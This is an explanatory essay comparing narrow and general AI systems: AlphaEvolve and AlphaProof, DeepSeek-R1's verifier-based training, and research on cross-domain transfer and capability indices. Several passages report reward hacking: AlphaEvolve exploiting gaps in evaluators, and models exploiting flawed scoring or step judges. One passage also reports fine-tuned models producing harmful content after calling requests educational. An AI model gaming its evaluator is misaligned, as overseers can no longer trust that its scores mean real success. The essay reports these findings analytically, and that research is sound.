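AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers, which may involve the square root of −1. The school method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

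The team gave AlphaEvolve the skeleton of a program that searches numerically for multiplication methods, and Gemini's edits improved the search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists changes, made over 15 successive mutations, to how the search starts, measures error and adjusts its guesses. The improved program, rather than Gemini itself, then found the method that uses 48 multiplications. Anyone can check that method with algebra, so it hardly matters here whether anyone understands the search.

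Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be large blocks, and multiplying blocks takes far more work than adding them. When a program applies a method to blocks within blocks, the work for an n-by-n matrix grows roughly as n raised to a fixed exponent. The exponent is 3 for the school method, about 2.807 for Strassen's and about 2.792 for any method with 48 multiplications.

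Other researchers have since improved on the result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improved numerical accuracy. As of October 2026, the best known method still needed 48 multiplications, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, where an earlier method needs only 47. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) cut the number of other operations, mostly additions, from 315 to 204.

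The number of those additions determines whether the method is practical. Counting only the leading term of the number of operations, the version with 315 additions would need fewer operations than a standard form of Strassen's method only for matrices with at least about 10^17 rows, which no computer could store. With 204 additions, the threshold drops to about a million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices into a more convenient form, it drops to about 4,500 rows, not counting the operations needed for the conversion.

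OpenAI has gone much further for ever larger matrices. Its AI proved in October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and in November that no lower one is, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, have since given a simpler proof that 9/4 is achievable, checked it in Lean and extended it beyond the complex numbers. These results describe how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, and do not give a better method for 4-by-4 matrices. Even before these results, mathematicians had methods with much lower exponents than AlphaEvolve's, so its record was only ever for the 4-by-4 size.

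### What AlphaEvolve can and cannot do in mathematics

In Google DeepMind's first tests on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was an 11-dimensional arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counts thirteen mathematical problems, apart from the matrix work, on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for its predecessor, FunSearch.

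In a larger trial, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They found that it works best when a smooth score measures whether each small change has helped. It is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but they doubt that it is the right tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

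The evaluator is also a weak point, because AlphaEvolve will exploit any gap in it. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, a candidate can score well despite being negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw several kinds of exploits like this.

Human knowledge still made a large difference. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property in a grid of q² points. It left out only on the order of q log q points. When the team added to the prompt that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without saying how, AlphaEvolve soon came close to that figure and eventually reached it. The team also reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

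Georgiev and colleagues took a few hours on average to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. As in ordinary experiments, many details of the goal become clear only after the first results.

### The two systems part by part

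"Narrow" can describe the network at the centre of a system, the data that went into it, the harness (the software that gives a model tools, feedback and repeated attempts) or the tasks the whole system can do.

| Part | AlphaProof | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | A prover that reads Lean goals and writes tactics | Gemini |
| Data | Problems and variants that Gemini wrote in Lean | The user's description and earlier programs, placed in the prompt |
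| Harness | Tree search, with Lean as the verifier | An evolutionary loop, with an evaluator from the user |
| Range of tasks | Statements that Lean and its library can express | Problems where a program can produce an answer and another can score it |

AlphaProof's network is narrow. It started out much like a small language model, but later training limited it to proving formal statements. It cannot answer questions or even suggest a possible answer to an Olympiad problem. Once trained, it can find proofs without Gemini. It did so in the two search-only rows of the benchmark table, where it already scored far above earlier provers on PutnamBench.

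AlphaEvolve has no specialised network. Apart from the language model, it consists of a database, code for writing prompts and an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues call the system "model-agnostic" and found that it performs better as the underlying model improves. On one simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a much more expensive one, but could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

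Other groups can build such a harness too. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system tested with freely downloadable models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests that much of AlphaEvolve's power comes from combining any capable language model with a good evaluator, although nine benchmarks are a small sample and the comparison did not control for computing budget.

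AlphaProof is narrow in what it can do, even though building it took a general model. The best argument for calling it partly general is its training data, since without Gemini's translations it would have had thousands of training problems instead of millions. But Gemini supplied mostly questions, and the network learned to answer them from proofs that it found itself and Lean checked. This training gave the prover none of Gemini's ability to write an essay or debug a website. Similarly, AlphaGeometry 2's language model is based on Gemini, but Google DeepMind trained it from scratch on artificial geometry data, so it uses Gemini's design but has none of Gemini's knowledge.

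The system that scored 28 points at the Olympiad was narrow even if it is taken to include Gemini and the human translators, because the combination was built for competition mathematics and could do little else. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test complete systems suggests including them, which would change who gets credit for the score.

AlphaEvolve looks narrow because of its harness. Gemini can draft a contract, but AlphaEvolve cannot improve one unless somebody writes a program that scores contracts. Novikov and colleagues say that the need for automatic evaluation rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. The limit is somewhat flexible, because AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to score with a program, such as how simple a solution is. A language model could in principle grade contracts too, but its grades would be less reliable than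 a mathematical check. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

A score also cannot prove a general claim. It can show that one arrangement of spheres is valid, but not that no better one exists. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* notes that AI discoveries in mathematics need either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify them. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues combined three systems to get a computer-checkable proof. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, Gemini Deep Think (a version of Gemini built for long reasoning) proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof served as a specialised tool for translating the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof used more advanced mathematics and was too difficult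 for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as "rapidly becoming a versatile, general-purpose system". The applications it lists are varied. AlphaEvolve cut one type of error in a DNA-sequencing model by 30%, made a logistics company's delivery routes 10.4% more efficient, and helped another AI model find workable solutions to over 88% of power-grid problems, up from 14%. Google also used it on its own chips and AI training. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses through Google Cloud, so it has a commercial reason to stress the system's breadth.

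Georgiev and colleagues, several of them from the same company, had written six months earlier that AlphaEvolve is not a general-purpose solver even within mathematics. Both descriptions are fair, because AlphaEvolve works in many subjects but always on the same kind of task, finding a program that gets a higher score. AlphaProof belongs at level one or two on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale. AlphaEvolve is hard to place because the model inside it is at least at level three, but the harness uses only part of what that model can do.

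AlphaEvolve is better understood as a way of using a general model than as a narrow system. Its record-setting results show what Gemini could do with thousands of attempts and a reliable way to score them, so they are evidence about the frontier of general models. AlphaProof's results mainly show what a specialised network can learn from a verifier. A restraint criterion that applied only to newly trained networks would cover AlphaProof but miss AlphaEvolve, which runs on existing Gemini models.

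## Which methods passed from narrow systems into general models?

Google DeepMind has made the strongest claim that its narrow systems helped its general ones. In March 2026, Hassabis wrote that AlphaProof had helped lay "the foundation for our most capable general models", and that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He also attributed Gemini Deep Think's gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad to an approach "inspired by AlphaGo".

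He doesn't name the techniques or say whether Gemini got code, training data or only an idea from the earlier systems, or how much worse it would be without them. He is most specific in Hassabis and Manyika, where he describes Deep Think as translating a problem into a formal language and reworking the proof until it is verifiably correct. That would make it very similar to AlphaProof. But when Google DeepMind announced the medal in July 2025, it described a model that worked in ordinary language from start to finish. The announcement is probably more reliable, because it was written to describe that one system.

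Koray Kavukcuoglu, who replaced Hassabis as head of the laboratory in August 2026, explains Gemini's recent gains differently. According to the Chinese news agency report *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (Cailianshe, 2026), he credits recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. This doesn't contradict Hassabis, since a model can have several sources of strength.

Google doesn't publish enough about Gemini's training for outsiders to check either account. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published much more about its reasoning model R1, including what failed, so R1 is a better place to look for AlphaGo's methods.

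### Reinforcement learning against a verifier

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) first describes a model called R1-Zero, a name that echoes AlphaGo Zero. R1-Zero starts as a general language model that has learned to predict text. For each training question, it writes 16 answers. A program then checks each one, either by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. (The model earns a second reward for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format.) Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its score,

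A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, no answer stands out and the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in this way, slightly more than the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, because the team suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. AlphaGo Zero's results had suggested that learning from human games could limit a Go program in the same way.

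| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaProof | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A network trained on code, mathematics and human Lean proofs | A general language model trained on text |
| Source of problems | Its own games | About 80 million machine-translated statements | Questions with known answers |
| Verifier | The rules of Go | Lean | Answer matching and test cases |
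| Learned value estimate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search in training | Yes | Yes | No |

So a published general model uses the method, which looks a lot like what AlphaGo did. In one respect, R1-Zero is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, explains that DeepMind improved AlphaGo's imitation network with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes the moves in won games more likely and those in lost games less likely. R1-Zero's training makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, in much the same way. AlphaGo Zero instead learned by imitating its own search.

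Resemblance is weak evidence that one method came from another, though, and DeepSeek traces its algorithm instead to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. DeepSeek's algorithm is a simplified form of PPO, which developers were already using widely to train language models before R1. Research on narrow tasks did contribute to general models here, but the tasks were standard test problems that many laboratories used, and developing PPO did not require building the world's best Go player.

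AlphaProof came too late to be the source, at least outside Google. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Hubert and colleagues didn't publish the full method until November 2025, ten months after R1, and they cite both o1 and R1 as related work. They also cite earlier provers that combined a language model with feedback from a proof checker. AlphaProof could still have influenced Gemini within the company, and Hassabis claims no more than that.

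The method also has limited reach in general models. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on reliable rewards. No program can check helpfulness, so DeepSeek trained a separate model to predict preferences, using 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use risked teaching R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring.

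### Self-play and machine-generated problems

In Go, self-play supplies new positions to learn from and an opponent about as strong as the learner. R1-Zero learns from its own attempts, as in self-play, but it has no opponent and its questions come from a fixed collection. The questions don't get harder as the model improves, and those it always gets right stop contributing to its training. AlphaProof doesn't have self-play in the full sense either, because it needed Gemini to supply its problems.

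General models train on a great deal of machine-generated material, but much of it consists of solutions rather than problems. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says that developers now feed models large amounts of synthetic reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. He estimates that this alone brings a model 80% of the way to its final performance, according to Zhang's report on a podcast discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. This is one practitioner's estimate, but DeepSeek's results are consistent with it. A 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained on worked answers from R1 scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%.

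Distillation trains a model to imitate another that takes more compute to run. AlphaGo Zero used a similar method, training its network to imitate the results of a slow search. But DeepSeek traces distillation to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

AlphaProof's own contribution was to generate problems without knowing the answers and use Lean to check which attempts had succeeded. Gemini could plausibly have inherited this method, because Google already had the problems and the checker, and a company that trains on questions with known answers will eventually run short of hard ones. But several teams seem to have arrived at the idea at about the same time. Hubert and colleagues cite other groups that were training models on a problem while trying to solve it. One group used the majority answer as the reward, and another generated simpler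 versions of integration problems and checked the results numerically.

### Tree search and learned value estimates

DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo's search and failed. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the attempt among its unsuccessful experiments and names AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the inspiration.

The team prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged reasoning steps, so that the search could treat each step like a move in a game. Monte Carlo tree search then explored different sequences of steps, guided by a value model that estimated how promising each partial answer was. The team trained both the language model and the value model on the question-and-answer pairs the search found, then repeated the process, aiming for the same cycle of improvement as in AlphaGo Zero.

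The number of possible continuations was one obstacle. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^5000 different answers of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10^360 possible sequences of moves in a typical game of Go. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on answers that were better than similar answers but still wrong.

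The value model was the other obstacle. It guided every step of the search, so its errors affected everything the search produced, and it was hard to train well enough to keep improving. DeepSeek had similar trouble with rewards for individual reasoning steps. It is hard to define where a step of ordinary reasoning ends, and harder to judge automatically whether the step is correct. If another model is trained to judge the steps, the language model can exploit flaws in its judgements to earn rewards.

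These problems help explain why tree search worked for AlphaProof. Proofs in Lean have clear steps, and Lean checks each one, whereas a language model reasoning in English has neither clear steps nor a checker. Tree search may therefore transfer well only to tasks with a formal structure.

R1 dropped the learned value estimate as well. PPO normally uses a second network to predict the reward, then compares the actual reward with that prediction. R1's algorithm uses the average reward of the 16 answers instead, which saves the compute a second network would need. This comparison shows whether a whole answer was better than average, but not which step went wrong in a bad one.

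DeepSeek cautioned that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable. It found that tree search could improve answers when paired with a value model trained in advance, but it failed to get the search and the model to keep improving each other.

*DeepSearch* (2025) later had more success with search during training. It added tree search to reinforcement learning with a verifier, to help models that had stopped improving because they kept exploring the same kinds of solution. Its model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best result at the time for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and needed 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip) than simply training for longer. This is good evidence that search can help a language model learn. But the model was tiny by current standards and the tests were all in mathematics, so we can infer little from it about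 how developers train the largest models.

### More computation per question

Test-time compute is the method that most plausibly carried over from games, although its form changed. AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 Elo points by searching before each move. A reasoning model instead uses the extra computation to write a chain of thought, a long intermediate text in which it works through the problem before answering.

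R1-Zero's chains of thought got longer during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. The model began to check its work, abandon approaches that weren't working and try alternatives. DeepSeek describes this as a kind of search within the text. But R1-Zero produced a single sequence of text, so it had to detect a mistake and go back, whereas AlphaGo kept many possible continuations in memory and compared their scores.

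Extra computation does little for a model that hasn't learned to use it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, got 9.3% on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that only to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. A reasoning model has to learn its search behaviour in training, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search was a separate program that engineers could attach to a finished network.

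Noam Brown, one of the main contributors to o1, says the same pattern holds on almost any reasoning benchmark, with models doing better the longer they think. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he explains that waiting time eventually becomes the limit, so OpenAI now runs many agents in parallel. The system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Brown says that running agents in parallel is less efficient than one long line of thought, because no single agent has all the context, and that the science of doing it at such a scale is still poor.

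Thore Graepel, who helped to build AlphaGo, doesn't think any of this amounts to what AlphaGo did. He cites the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's policy network put the chance of a human expert playing that move at about 1 in 10,000, and Graepel argues that the program found it through search, which overrode that initial estimate. He sees a chain of thought as a longer run of next-token prediction, with no separate process to judge it. Jiqizhixin's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises his essay and the argument that followed.

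Graepel also objected that language models keep no explicit record of what they believe and how confident they are, that their knowledge and reasoning are tangled in the same weights, and that they often make up an explanation after reaching an answer by another route. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all three complaints apply to people too. Graepel answered that people reason well only with help, such as pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud asked whether giving similar tools to a language model would be enough.

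Duvenaud has the stronger argument on whether language models can reason, because a definition of reasoning that excludes a system capable of solving Navier–Stokes isn't very useful. But Graepel's description of how the models work is largely right for R1, which has no search tree and no separate evaluator. If those were AlphaGo's central methods, R1 uses less of AlphaGo's approach than talk of its legacy suggests.

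Graepel's view is also hard to reconcile with Hassabis's claim that Gemini uses AlphaGo's techniques, and Graepel worked at Google DeepMind until the summer of 2026. They could both be right if Gemini uses AlphaGo's way of learning but not its search. Neither is neutral, since Hassabis was writing for an anniversary and Graepel has founded a company, Metis Reasoning, to build what he says language models lack. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, reports that the company's white paper describes problems "that no amount of scaling can solve".

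### People who moved from games to general models

Methods can also pass between projects through the people who know them. At Google DeepMind, David Silver, Aja Huang and Julian Schrittwieser worked on both AlphaGo and AlphaProof, and Thomas Hubert worked on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero before AlphaProof. Kavukcuoglu, now responsible for Gemini, co-authored the 2016 AlphaGo paper.

Before working on reasoning models, Brown developed the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, which beat professional players. Both programs searched for better strategies during play instead of relying only on strategies computed beforehand. His current work applies the same principle to language by letting models think for longer and in parallel. Schulman worked on reinforcement learning for robots and games before moving to training language models at OpenAI.

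These careers show that people with the relevant experience were in a position to use it, but not how much of it was useful. Brown might have learned from his poker work that computing during play was worth trying, without gaining any algorithm that o1 could use. Such judgement is hard to trace because it leaves no citations or code, but it may have mattered more than any single technique.

### What AlphaFold gave to language models

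Little evidence suggests that any method passed from AlphaFold to language models, and Hassabis names none. He sees AlphaGo and AlphaFold as sharing the idea of a trained network that narrows down the possibilities, which also describes language models fairly well. But that idea applies to neural networks in general, and AlphaFold didn't introduce it.

Dean's list of AlphaGo's descendants includes AlphaProof and several systems for designing chips and algorithms. She leaves out AlphaFold, AlphaCode (a programming system) and AlphaEvolve, which in her view don't seem to build on AlphaGo's ideas despite the shared Alpha name. AlphaFold's most distinctive parts, such as the triangle updates and the structure module, rely on facts about three-dimensional shapes that have no obvious counterpart in text. Its recycling, in which the network runs again on its own output, is more general, but recurrent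 neural networks had done something similar for decades.

### Would general models have got there anyway?

Even if general models clearly inherited methods from AlphaGo, that would not show that they came sooner because of it. Reinforcement learning and tree search are both older than AlphaGo. REINFORCE dates from 1992, as does TD-Gammon, an IBM program that learned backgammon by self-play, and Go programs were already using Monte Carlo tree search in the 2000s. Dean describes AlphaGo as a combination of existing methods at very large scale with careful engineering. Its new idea was to use learned networks in the tree search, and DeepSeek couldn't get that combination to work when training R1.

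The main obstacle may have been the lack of a good enough language model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on its AIME tests. As their answers got longer, the models started to repeat themselves. The same approach worked on larger models. This suggests that someone who knew everything about AlphaGo in 2018 could not have built R1, because no suitable starting model existed.

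The method's success did not depend on model size alone. DeepSeek later got it to work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before o1, so it can't have learned to reason from the output of a public reasoning model. A strong mathematical base and a verifier were apparently enough for the method to work.

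If the base model was the bottleneck, AlphaGo can only have shortened the delay between the arrival of suitable language models and someone's decision to train them this way, probably by no more than about two years. It would have saved more time if its success had also drawn people and money into reinforcement learning, so that better tools were ready when the language models arrived.

Work on narrow systems could even have delayed general models. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, describes the invention of GPT as a leap away from DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence through games. Alec Radford of OpenAI had a hunch that predicting the next token across huge amounts of text would work better. On that account, the games programme kept some very capable researchers away from the work that became the foundation of today's general models. On a smaller scale,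 AlphaGo's influence led DeepSeek to spend time on a tree search that failed.

Google could get better evidence by training two versions of a smaller Gemini, one with the data and methods that came from AlphaProof and one without, and comparing them. This would measure what AlphaProof contributes now, but it wouldn't show whether somebody would soon have invented a substitute. Dated research proposals from the teams behind o1 and Gemini's reasoning models would help answer that second question, because they would show which earlier work the teams had in mind and what they tried first.

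The most persuasive evidence that AlphaGo made little difference would be other groups discovering its methods independently. But DeepMind published those methods in 2016 and 2017, and almost everyone in the field has read them, so no group that later built a reasoning model can show that it would have found them on its own. A narrow system's effect would be easier to assess if its developers had kept its methods secret. If other laboratories still arrived at the same methods, the developers could argue that their system hadn't advanced the general frontier.

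## Does training in one domain make a general model better at others?

A method such as reinforcement learning can pass between projects that share no code. Skill can also spread within a single model. Training a general model heavily on mathematics changes the same weights it uses to write programs or answer medical questions, so the training may improve or damage those abilities. Such an improvement is called transfer. AlphaFold cannot produce it because it shares no weights with Gemini or any other general model.

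Transfer matters when a developer trains a general model, rather than a narrow system, to lead in one domain. If mathematics training makes a general model better at most other things, any developer who pursues a lead in mathematics this way also advances the general frontier.

### Training only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 freely downloadable reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. Gains transferred more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. But the models also differed in size, design and data, so the team ran a controlled experiment.

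Researchers used the same 47,000 mathematics examples to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had not yet been trained to reason or follow instructions. One copy was trained to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and another was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards based only on its final answers.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
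|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both copies improved in science and planning, but the one trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues think imitation changed the model more broadly than reinforcement learning did. When they asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 tokens in the reply, compared with 158 for imitation. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical argument.

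Some of these scores exaggerate the change in ability. HaluEval's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half right. A score of 2.3% probably means the imitator rarely answered in the required format. The jump in planning may be partly due to the model learning to format its answers properly.

### Imitation can transfer too

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak transfer after training the same base model to imitate solutions for one pass through their data. When they trained for longer, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, but later recovered and surpassed the original model's. After eight passes, programming scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and instruction-following scores from 64.2% to 68.9%.

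Even training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, improved the model in other domains. Imitating only long Countdown solutions raised its programming score to 43.8% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without the habits. Training on poor solutions lowered performance, and one such dataset cut the programming score to 20.4%.

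The long solutions also made the models more likely to produce harmful content, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes.

Comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation have often given reinforcement learning more training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a model's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. A model trained to imitate one correct solution per problem did worse, but the reinforcement learning model had learned from eight attempts per problem. When the imitation model was trained on the same total number of attempts, about 138,000, including some 98,000 with wrong answers, it did as well as the reinforcement learning model. With the best mixture of sources, it did better.

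Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets helped because they contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem. But 90% of the best mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the method still requires doing reinforcement learning first.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests that unfavourable training conditions, rather than imitation itself, may explain the poor results. Developers can no longer safely assume that training a model by imitation will confine its gains to mathematics.

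### How far the gains reach

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a dataset of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in six domains. They trained separate copies of a model on 3,000 problems from a single domain, then tested each copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose readily with training in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will do improved much only when the model trained on that kind of problem.

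The team attributes this to the base model's earlier training on a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Training in another domain could bring out abilities the model already had in these subjects, but the less familiar domains required new skills.

Transfer was also weaker on harder tests. Training on mostly hard mathematics problems, instead of a mixture, raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

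Subjects such as law and medicine seem to gain even less. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 percentage points in mathematics and 5.82 in coding, but lost 0.27 on tests that draw on knowledge of fields such as law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on mathematics only. It gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 on everything else, and the gap grew during training before levelling off.

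The gains in coding may have little to do with mathematics itself. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score on the HumanEval coding test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. They then trained the original model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests instead, using a second model to score the replies. This raised the HumanEval score to 82.3% and improved mathematics almost as much as the mathematics training had. The results differed far more in conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after mathematics training and to 61.2% after chat training.

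Better formatting explains little of the gain in mathematics. After the chat training, the share of problems answered wrongly because of faulty reasoning on one mathematics test fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. Formatting errors never exceeded 1.8%.

If very different kinds of reinforcement learning produce similar gains, they are probably drawing out abilities the model had already learned from text. A developer can get most of that gain only once. The controlled experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and most started from a model that had not yet learned to reason at length. Today's leading models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

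Hu and colleagues came closest to that situation, because their model had first learned to reason from R1's solutions. They also found some of the weakest transfer. But their model had only 1.5 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. An AI company could provide much better evidence by training a current leading model further on mathematics alone and publishing its scores on tests in other domains.

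### Why benchmark scores rise together

General models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, though this may not mean that transfer between domains is strong. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and it was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

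Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation. The first sum captures about half of the variation, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights. The second sum captures much less, and is highest for models that are good at agent tasks such as operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

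The common factor has two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

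Epoch AI cites AlphaGo as an example of the contingent case. It also counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmark scores that cover many years of models will correlate even if the abilities they measure are barely related.

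Experiments that change a single model's training are better evidence than these correlations. They suggest that the abilities needed for mathematics, coding and science overlap a good deal, but overlap much less with those needed for logic puzzles or law.

### What a capabilities index does with a narrow system

Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now uses 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical model behind it. In the index, a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

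1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

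Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This fits the idea that training on checkable problems improves models generally. But several of the most heavily weighted benchmarks in the common factor test mathematics, coding or science, where the experiments found the most transfer, so an index with more law and medicine might have sped up less.

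A hypothetical example shows how a narrow system would score on such an index. It uses a plain average instead of Epoch AI's curve to keep the arithmetic simple.

| System | Proteins | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Office work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model A | 20 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| General model B | 25 | 70 | 68 | 64 | 58 | 57 |
| Protein specialist | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

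The specialist is far ahead on proteins but has the lowest average, so the best average is still 57 after its release. If model B acquired all of the specialist's skill, its protein score would rise by 70 points. That would add 14 points to its average across five tests, but only 1.7 points across 41 tests.
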